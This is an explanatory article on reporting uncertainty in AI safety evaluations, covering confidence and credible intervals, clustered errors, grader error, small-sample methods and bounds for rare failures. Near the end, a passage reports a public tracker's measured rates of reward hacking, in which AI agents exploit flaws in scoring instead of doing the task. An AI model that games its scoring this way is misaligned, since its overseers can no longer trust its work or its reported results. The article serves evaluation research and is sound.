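# Reporting uncertainty in AI safety evaluations: confidence intervals and the errors they leave out

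## What an evaluation score estimates and what can make it wrong

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully or has an ability that someone could use to do harm. The tester, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside research group, runs the model on a fixed collection of questions or tasks (the test set), grades each response, and usually summarizes the grades as one number, most often a rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety test sets and found that 166 use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure, typically with no confidence interval.

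Suppose a developer sends an AI model 500 harmful requests, gets harmful answers to 30 of them, and reports a harmful-answer rate of 6%. Most of the errors that can affect a real score can also affect this hypothetical one.

### Three claims behind one figure

A reader could take the 6% to mean any of these:

1. On these 500 prompts, the AI model gives a harmful answer 6% of the time.
2. On prompts like these, it gives a harmful answer about 6% of the time.
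3. When real users ask it for something harmful, it gives a harmful answer about 6% of the time.

Each claim has its own *target quantity* (statisticians say "estimand"), which is what the score should estimate. A score of 30 out of 500 is good evidence about these prompts, fair evidence about similar ones, and poor evidence about real users until someone has checked how the prompts compare with what users ask.

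In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the questions in the test set, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. The word "accuracy" suits tests with right answers, but the same distinction applies to a harmful-answer rate. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the test questions, but this is weak evidence that it would do better on similar new ones.

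Generalised accuracy requires a population that the questions were drawn from, and usually there isn't one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks analysts to suppose that the questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the AI company's plain-language account of Miller's paper, calls this population the "question universe". In practice, someone wrote the 500 prompts, collected them, or had another AI model generate them, rather than sampling them at random. The most defensible reading of "prompts like these" is probably the prompts that the same people would have produced if they had kept going.

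The failure rate on real users' harmful requests also depends on the mix of those requests. Suppose 100 of the 500 prompts wrap the request in a role-play, and 25 of the 30 failures come from those. The AI model then fails on 25% of role-play prompts and 1.25% of the rest. If only 1% of real harmful requests use role-play, the overall failure rate in use is about 1.5%. If 60% do, the same model's rate is 15.5%.

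Yu and colleagues illustrate this with real data on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in one test set and 95.1% of the prompts about hate and toxicity, so its failure rates differed by a factor of about two. Multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of request appeared in a collection of real chatbot conversations gives roughly 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate and toxicity failures per 100,000 queries. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a raw score an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability".

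### What the interval around 6% means

If the developer could get a fresh 500 prompts from the same source and run the test again, the count would probably not be 30. It might be 24, or 37. *Sampling error* is the gap between a result and the target quantity that comes from this sort of chance: which prompts turned up, and how the AI model happened to answer them on that run. The *standard error* is its typical size. Miller's formula for a rate gives

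$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500}} \approx 0.0106,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, which here means from 3.9% to 8.1%.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew their own prompts and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the *coverage*. Researchers can't observe coverage in a single real test, but they can measure it in a simulation, where they set the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran such simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Intervals are *calibrated* when coverage equals the stated share and *overconfident* when it is lower.

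The true rate is a fixed number that the interval from 3.9% to 8.1% either contains or doesn't, so saying that it has a 95% chance of lying in that interval is wrong. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, includes this error. It adds that, even when the interval is read correctly, the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation were correct.

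People who use statistics professionally often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire's method, so the 2% figure deserves some caution. Another common mistake is to expect 95% of repeat tests to land inside the first interval. Under ideal conditions about 83% do, because each repeat has its own sampling error.

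With a 95% Bayesian *credible interval*, an analyst can say that the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, provided they accept the prior distribution used to calculate it. The prior sets out how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and the analyst updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where every rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible. For 30 failures and 470 passes, it gives a Beta(31, 471) distribution, and the middle 95% of that runs from about 4.2% to 8.4%. This nearly matches the confidence interval because 500 results outweigh such a vague prior. An analyst who had seen twenty earlier versions score below 3% would choose a different prior and get a lower interval. The credible interval also depends on all the other assumptions behind the confidence interval, so if the grader was wrong, both are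 wrong in the same way.

Both intervals concern the rate on similar prompts. The uncertainty in the rate on these exact 500 depends on how much each prompt's result varies between runs, which can't be measured with one run per prompt. If 30 of the prompts always produce a harmful answer and the other 470 never do, every rerun gives 30 failures and 6% is exact. If each prompt instead has a 6% chance of producing a harmful answer, the count varies about as much between reruns as it would with new prompts. NIST accordingly describes the simple formula's intervals as too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of prompts) but valid for generalised accuracy (on similar prompts). The standard error of 1.1 points doesn't measure whether the prompts resemble real users' requests.

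### Where errors enter

The table goes in order from writing the prompts to using the score in a decision. Several rows describe *bias*, which is error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as the tester adds questions.

| Where the error enters | What it could be in the example | Do more questions reduce it? | Does the usual interval include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks: luck of the draw | This batch happens to have more hard prompts than the next would | Yes | Yes |
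| Choice of tasks: gaps and imbalance | No prompt builds up to its request over several messages | No | No |
| Test set-up | Customers run the AI model with tools and instructions that the test lacked | No | No |
| The AI model's random variation | The same prompt gets a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next | Yes, and so do reruns | Yes |
| Grading | The grader flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones | Chance inconsistency, yes; a consistent lean, no | Chance inconsistency only |
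| Statistical assumptions | The 500 prompts are really 50 requests, each reworded ten times | Small-sample error, yes; a wrong assumption, no | No |
| Transfer to real use | Users ask for other things, and try again after a refusal | No | No |

Survey researchers call gaps in the choice of tasks "coverage error", which is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence interval. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of a toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech, so its estimates will be precise but incomplete. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test set can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering its subject, so repeating the test won't expose the problem. Such gaps are probably common. In Yu and colleagues' review, 170 of the 210 test sets cover only predefined risks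 with predetermined triggers.

A test set can also lump together too many kinds of request. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied how 81 AI models responded to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Of these, 199 ask for something harmful outright, 99 embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate scale for each kind of request predicted held-out results better than the best single-scale model, with an error of 0.258 compared with 0.322. This is evidence against a single tendency to refuse behind the score. Stewart and colleagues limit the finding to this pool of AI models, but it means that two AI models with the same 6% could have quite different faults, such as reciting song lyrics and explaining how to make a weapon.

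The test set-up covers the format of the questions, their instructions, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives an AI model tools and runs it as an agent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six AI models on four safety test sets, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 graded results. A scaffold that splits each question into parts and merges the answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but some scores moved in opposite directions. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. In a separate experiment, Gringras changed questions from multiple choice to open-ended, keeping them otherwise identical. Scores moved by about 5 to 20 points, much more than a standard error of 1.1 points. The open-ended answers needed a different grading method,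 so this gap reflects both set-up and grading.

The AI model's own randomness is the easiest of these sources of error to handle, but some testers report intervals that include nothing else. They rerun a fixed set of tasks and measure only the spread between reruns, which leaves out even the chance variation in which tasks were chosen. Messing advises readers to treat such an interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

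Grading can be a major source of error. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and catches every harmful one, about ten of the 30 failures are spurious and the true rate is nearer 4%. Adding more prompts would not remove this two-point excess. Graders also disagree. Messing had three AI models grade the same 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test set, and attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice of grader and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. Across his safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that allowed for graders, wording and their interactions. A correction of that size would raise the example's standard error from 1.1 points to between 2.3 and 3.5.

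The assumptions in the calculation can also introduce error. The formula above treats the 500 results as independent. But reworded versions of one request form a *cluster*, a group of questions whose results tend to agree, and 500 clustered prompts provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Some scores need more complex statistical models, such as a curve fitted to results on tasks of different lengths, and the shape of that curve is also an assumption.

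*Modelling error* comes from the assumptions that turn raw results into the reported claim, such as fitting a curve of the wrong shape or assuming that test tasks resemble real ones. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) consider an AI model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. They argue that it should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. Real users also don't follow a test script. They can rephrase a refused request and try again, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 46% of the time.

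### Scores and thresholds

Developers use test results to decide when an AI model needs stronger safeguards and whether to release it. Barnett and Thiergart describe this reliance in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which depend on tests to detect warning signs before a model develops a dangerous ability. Developers usually make these decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards above 5%. The score of 6% is over the threshold, but the interval extends down to 3.9%, so sampling error alone could explain the excess. If the threshold is 10%, the whole interval lies below it and the model appears fit for release. But even the smallest shift in the range Gringras measured for question format would raise the score from 6% to 11%.

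Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall score across his four test sets at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. He concluded that such a score cannot support a decision on whether to deploy.

When an evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, errors from the set-up tend to make the score too low, because a poor set-up can hide an ability far more easily than it can create the appearance of one. In initial results on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of vulnerability. Barnett and Thiergart report that the same model exploited 71% of them after a single attempt when it used a new scaffold from a project called Naptime. They regard a test result as a lower bound on what an AI model can do. An interval of a few points around the original 5% could have been correct for the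 original set-up, but it would not have helped anyone estimate what an attacker could do with a better one.

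## Calculating an interval from a fixed set of test questions

The usual interval covers sampling error alone, and even that takes some care to calculate. The simplest version treats every graded answer as an independent pass or fail. If the AI model passes with probability $p$, one answer has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, and the square root turns it into a standard error:

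$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an AI model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

This formula applies only to pass-or-fail scores. When a grader gives partial credit, Miller calculates the variance from the scores themselves. Meta also used the pass-or-fail formula for partial-credit scores in its report on the Llama 3 models. This tends to make the intervals too wide, because partial scores usually lie closer to their average than zeros and ones do.

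Much of current practice goes back to Miller's November 2024 paper, which took formulas already standard in the social sciences and applied them to AI tests. Miller treated the questions as a sample from an unseen population and worked out what this implies for repeated runs, grouped questions, comparisons between AI models and test size.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Sampling error comes partly from the draw of questions and partly from the AI model's random variation between runs. Let $x_i$ be the AI model's chance of passing question $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance between runs on that question. If the tester runs every question $K$ times and averages, the variance of the overall score is

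$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding runs per question reduces only the second, the variance between runs. In Miller's illustration, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

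With 200 such questions, the margin is 6.9 points if each is asked once, 4.9 if each is asked four times and 4.0 if each is asked an unlimited number of times. Asking 200 questions four times produces 800 answers, but asking 800 different questions once each would give a smaller margin of 3.5 points. Testers often rerun old questions anyway, because good ones take a lot of work to write.

In the same illustration, a tester runs 200 questions ten times. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the variation between runs counts, and the margin is 1.8 points. For generalised accuracy, the correct method is to average the ten runs of each question and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages, which gives a margin of 4.4 points. Treating all the answers as separate questions, with $n = 2{,}000$ in the simple formula, gives 2.2 points, which is wrong for both kinds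 of accuracy.

How much reruns help depends on the test. NIST compared two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. One part asks word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were less consistent from run to run on the logic questions, while the table questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more.

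Some testers try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into an AI model's choice of words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero on a true-or-false test, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of passing becomes a certain pass and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is no lower than before, and reruns can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, for example from 67% to 75% if the chances of passing are spread evenly from one-third to 1.

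When the AI model answers immediately with a single token (a word or part of a word), a better method is to use the probability it gives to the correct token as the score. This removes run-to-run variation completely. The method doesn't work when the AI model reasons at length before answering, as current models usually do.

### Questions that come in groups

The simple formula also treats the results as independent, which is wrong for clusters. An AI model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

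$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall average, and the inner sum covers the questions in cluster $c$. If the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

When all clusters have $m$ questions and the results within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, the variance is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the simple variance. Suppose the 200 questions above come in 40 groups of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group. The variance is then multiplied by $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. The standard error grows by the square root of 3, from 3.2 to 5.6 points, and the margin grows from 6.4 to 11.0 points. The interval around the 70% score now runs from about 59% to 81%, as wide as 67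 independent questions would give. With a correlation of 1, it would be as wide as 40 independent questions would give.

Miller measured the effect by running Anthropic's AI models on three public test sets. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions per passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

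| Test set | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would give the same precision) is about a third as large. Readers can't tell this from the number of questions alone, so Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside it.

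Clusters in safety tests are often less obvious than passages of text. If an AI model writes 500 prompts from 20 templates, the template is probably the cluster. A reasonable rule is to cluster on whatever a tester would have to replace to get a really new test.

### Comparing two AI models and choosing the number of questions

A developer may want to know whether a new AI model is safer than the last one. If the two took different tests, or if their developers published only the overall scores, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. When both answered the same questions, the tester can do better by subtracting the scores question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's notation,

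$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}.$$

Suppose AI model A gets 70% of 200 independent questions right and B gets 77%. Without pairing, the 7-point difference has a margin of 8.6 points, so the interval includes zero. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the margin to 6.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 13.1. Pairing requires no extra testing, but the tester must keep the results for each question. If the questions are clustered, the same cluster correction applies to the differences on each question.

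*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated runs, recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. This rule is simple and cautious, but it gives up the advantage of pairing. In the example, A's interval reaches 76.4% and B's starts at 71.2%, so a tester following the rule would not declare a difference. The paper also suggests adding runs until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is a sensible way to use a budget, as long as the tester remembers that more runs cannot remove the variance between questions.

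Testers can also calculate how many questions they need before they write any. To measure a rate near 70% to within 3 points takes about 900 independent questions, or about 2,700 in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5. For a paired comparison, Miller gives

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect and $\omega^2$ is the variance between questions in the gap between the two AI models. The $\sigma^2$ terms are again the variance between runs. The first factor is 7.85 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$.

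In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions when there is no variation between runs. He assumes evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the AI models, which makes $\omega^2$ 1/12 and the correct answer 727. He mistakenly uses 1/9, which fits a correlation of one-third. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, because few real tests have no variation between runs.

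Rearranged, the formula also gives the smallest difference that an existing test can reliably detect. For 198 questions, Miller calculates that increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers this difference from 13.2 points to 7.5 (12.9 to 6.8 with the correction). A test of that size would usually fail to detect a safety improvement of 3 points, however many times the tester ran it.

### Small test sets

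Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem states that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution more and more closely as their number grows. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. An AI model that gets 18 of 20 questions right has a 95% interval from 76.9% to 103.1% by the standard formula. If it gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width at all. (Tests with no observed failures need methods of their own.)

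Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated results. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The standard intervals did so less often than their confidence level implies, and much less often at the smallest sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating the score on random resamples of the results, also did poorly, because resampling can't make up for a sample too small to show the full range of outcomes. For example, if all 20 answers in the original sample are correct, every resample will also contain only correct answers.

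For independent passes and failures, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. The standard formula calculates the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method asks, for each possible true rate, whether the observed score would be surprising, and uses the standard error that belongs to that rate. The possible rates that survive form the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

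For 18 out of 20, Wilson's interval is 69.9% to 97.2%. A Bayesian interval that starts with every rate equally plausible is nearly identical. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. With 500 questions, the choice of interval hardly matters. For the 30 harmful answers in 500 discussed earlier, Wilson's interval is 4.2% to 8.4%, only slightly higher than the standard one.

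These simulations favored the Bayesian methods because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian calculation used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. They therefore repeated the experiments with priors that did not match. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as the standard formula's, which is more persuasive than the original result. The Wilson interval, which needs no prior, also did well.

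In another simulation, with questions in groups of five, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian statistical model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every number of groups tested, from 2 to 60. Paired comparisons between two AI models showed a similar pattern.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of independent questions. But a large test set often contains small subsets. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than 3 problems. A safety report that breaks down its overall failure rate by type of harm may need one method for the overall rate and another for the breakdown.

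Software can make the better intervals as easy to produce as the standard one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that recommends intervals for small AI evaluations. The paper reports no validation of the package's methods for repeated runs, which many small evaluations use.

### A result close to chance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%, while the estimated accuracy of human experts was 77%.

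Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5, which scored 60% on 92 runs, as "narrowly above chance". Wilson's interval for that score runs from about 50% to 69%, so its lower end is roughly at chance. They give half credit for ties, so both 55 and 55.5 correct answers round to 60%. A score of 55 is 1.88 standard errors above chance, just below the usual cutoff of 1.96, while 55.5 is 1.98 standard errors above chance, just past the cutoff.

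The pairs are also not independent, so even this interval is probably too narrow. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of those appear ten times each. If an AI model misjudges one of the four, it may get several pairs wrong. The pairs can't be grouped into simple clusters, because each belongs to two proposals, but the overlap adds uncertainty just as clustering would. If it raised the variance by half, the standard interval would run from about 48% to 72%. Baig and colleagues also scored the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four common proposals. Fable 5 got 62% of these right, which is slightly higher, but the interval is wider, from about 48% to 74%.

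The answer key has another kind of dependence, because one of the study's ten researchers supplied about 40% of the preferences that count as correct. For a claim about safety researchers in general, the researchers are a sample too, and a small one.

An interval for a single AI model also doesn't account for choosing that model as the best of 19. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored at least 55 out of 92 about half the time. This calculation is rough because real AI models tend to agree with one another. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. This pattern is some evidence of real ability, though it comes from the same 92 pairs.

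The comparison with human experts is better supported, since their score of 77% lies well above the interval's upper end. But the human score comes from only 85 pairs and has its own sampling error. It also depended on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to limit repeated proposals, and different random choices gave scores from 70% to 82%.

### Hierarchical statistical models

Corrections for grouping become awkward when several kinds of grouping overlap, as in *TASTE*. A *hierarchical statistical model* describes the groups directly. It includes a difficulty for each question and topic and an ability for each AI model, and estimates how much each of these varies.

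The clustered model that worked in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations is simple. It has an overall success rate $\theta$ and a separate rate for each group of questions, which varies around $\theta$. A number $d$ controls how alike the groups are. The correlation within a group is $1/(d+1)$, so the worked case with a correlation of 0.5 has $d = 1$. The analyst doesn't need to know $d$, because the calculation uses many values and gives more weight to those that fit the results better.

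Keller and colleagues use a related method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, in NIST AI 800-3. A basic version for passes and failures is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - b_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that AI model $j$ passes question $i$, $a_j$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The difficulties come from a bell-shaped distribution whose width the analyst estimates, and each topic can have its own average difficulty.

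They applied the method to 22 AI models on three test sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower. The fitted difficulties were higher for chemistry questions than for physics or biology ones, and were only weakly related to the difficulty labels supplied by the question writers. A question with an extreme difficulty estimate may have a wrong answer in the key, so the method also helps testers find mistakes.

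The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework fits hierarchical Bayesian models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to check whether ending a test early changes its conclusions. The paper compares a full run of 2,000 trials with the part of that run a stopping rule would have kept, matching the scores question by question. A hierarchical model then combines the comparisons from different test conditions into a single estimate of the effect of stopping early.

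Combining groups in a hierarchical model also pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. On average, these estimates are more accurate than the raw scores. Suppose an AI model gets all five questions on one topic right but averages 70% overall. Five questions are weak evidence for a success rate of 100%. In Bowyer and colleagues' model, with the overall rate fixed at 70%, the estimate for the topic is 95% if topics differ a great deal ($d = 1$) and 80% if they are fairly similar ($d = 10$).

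In a safety test, the same pull can hide a problem. Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to 6% of all prompts but to three of the five prompts about biological weapons. With $d = 10$, the estimated failure rate for that topic falls from 60% to 24%. The lower estimate is reasonable if the topic is one of many similar ones, but bad if the developer trained the model differently on biology or there was already reason to expect trouble there. A careful report would give the raw count next to the estimate.

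The narrower intervals also depend on the statistical model being roughly right. The basic version above assumes that a question which is harder for one AI model is harder for all of them. Stewart and colleagues found that separate scales for different kinds of harmful request predicted refusals better than one scale, which shows how this assumption can fail. The basic version also assumes that difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution, which would be wrong for a set that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones. With only a few topics, the results contain little information about how much topics vary in general, so a Bayesian interval may depend heavily on its prior. NIST points out that mixed models, unlike simple averages, provide ways to check some of their assumptions.

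The bootstrap can also account for grouping if the analyst resamples whole groups first and then the questions within them, as the evaluation organisation METR does for its time horizons.

### Many runs of 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Gray Swan's press release, the iAfrica article and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* all give Gray Swan's rates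 without confidence intervals.

Suppose Gray Swan ran each scenario 100 times, making 2,500 runs per AI model. The simple formula would give Fable 5.2's 4.1% a margin of 0.8 points. That margin would be about right if Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 4% of runs in every scenario. But Fable 5.2 would also score about 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. The standard error across scenarios would then be 4 points and the margin about 8, larger than the score. Running each scenario 10,000 times would not shrink that margin, because there would still be only 25 clusters, one of them with any cheating.

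GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 3.3 points. If a single scenario produced the whole lead, the paired interval for the difference would be 3.3 points plus or minus about 6.5. If Fable 5.2 instead cheated slightly more often in most of the 25 scenarios, the lead would be much better established. Telling these cases apart requires the scores for each scenario, not just the overall rates.

Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 differ by an average of 46.8 points across the 25 scenarios. Their scores on any one scenario can differ by at most 100 points, so they must differ on at least 12 scenarios, and sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

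A tester interested only in these 25 scenarios could ignore the variation between them. But Gray Swan's warning, quoted by TechRadar, is broader: "Agents meet chances like these many times a day in ordinary work." To estimate how often an agent would cheat in ordinary work, a tester has to treat the 25 scenarios as a small sample.

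## Estimating failures that are rare or never seen in testing

Suppose an AI model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses them all. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as it did for the perfect score on 20 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%.

A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

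$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.3%, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The real number could also be zero, since 1,000 clean trials are consistent with both. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean trials.

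The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehavior. They made the weaker assumption that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit found none, which gave an upper bound of 0.00286% on the rate of each kind, or about $20/n$ instead of $3/n$.

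### Exact bounds and the choice of prior

The Clopper-Pearson method solves the equation exactly and extends it to tests with some failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with a small chosen probability. If that probability is 5%, the limit is 0.299% for zero failures in 1,000 trials and 0.47% for one failure. Software usually splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, which raises the limit for zero failures to 0.37%. Either version is fine if the report states which one it uses.

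The table compares these limits with Bayesian bounds from several priors.

| Method | 95% upper bound after 0 failures in 1,000 | Failures allowed per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% | 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson, all 5% at the upper end | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% split between the ends | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| Bayesian, every rate equally plausible | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 1,900 |
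| Bayesian, prior worth 10,000 earlier clean trials | 0.027% | 270 |
| Bayesian, even odds that the AI model never fails | 0% | 0 |

The choice between vague priors matters a lot here, though it hardly mattered with 30 failures in 500. The Jeffreys prior, a standard default that favors rates near 0% and 100%, gives a bound about a third lower than the uniform prior does. It also halves the average estimate, from 0.10% to 0.05%. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys estimates for categories with no observed cases.

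The last two rows depend almost entirely on the prior. Results from a previous version might justify the 10,000 earlier trials, but only if the new version behaves similarly. In the last row, the analyst assigns a 50% probability to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all other rates. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability of a zero rate is 99.9%, so the 95% bound is zero. Few people would accept that prior for an AI model, but readers given only the bound wouldn't know it had been used.

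### Twenty versions of fifty prompts

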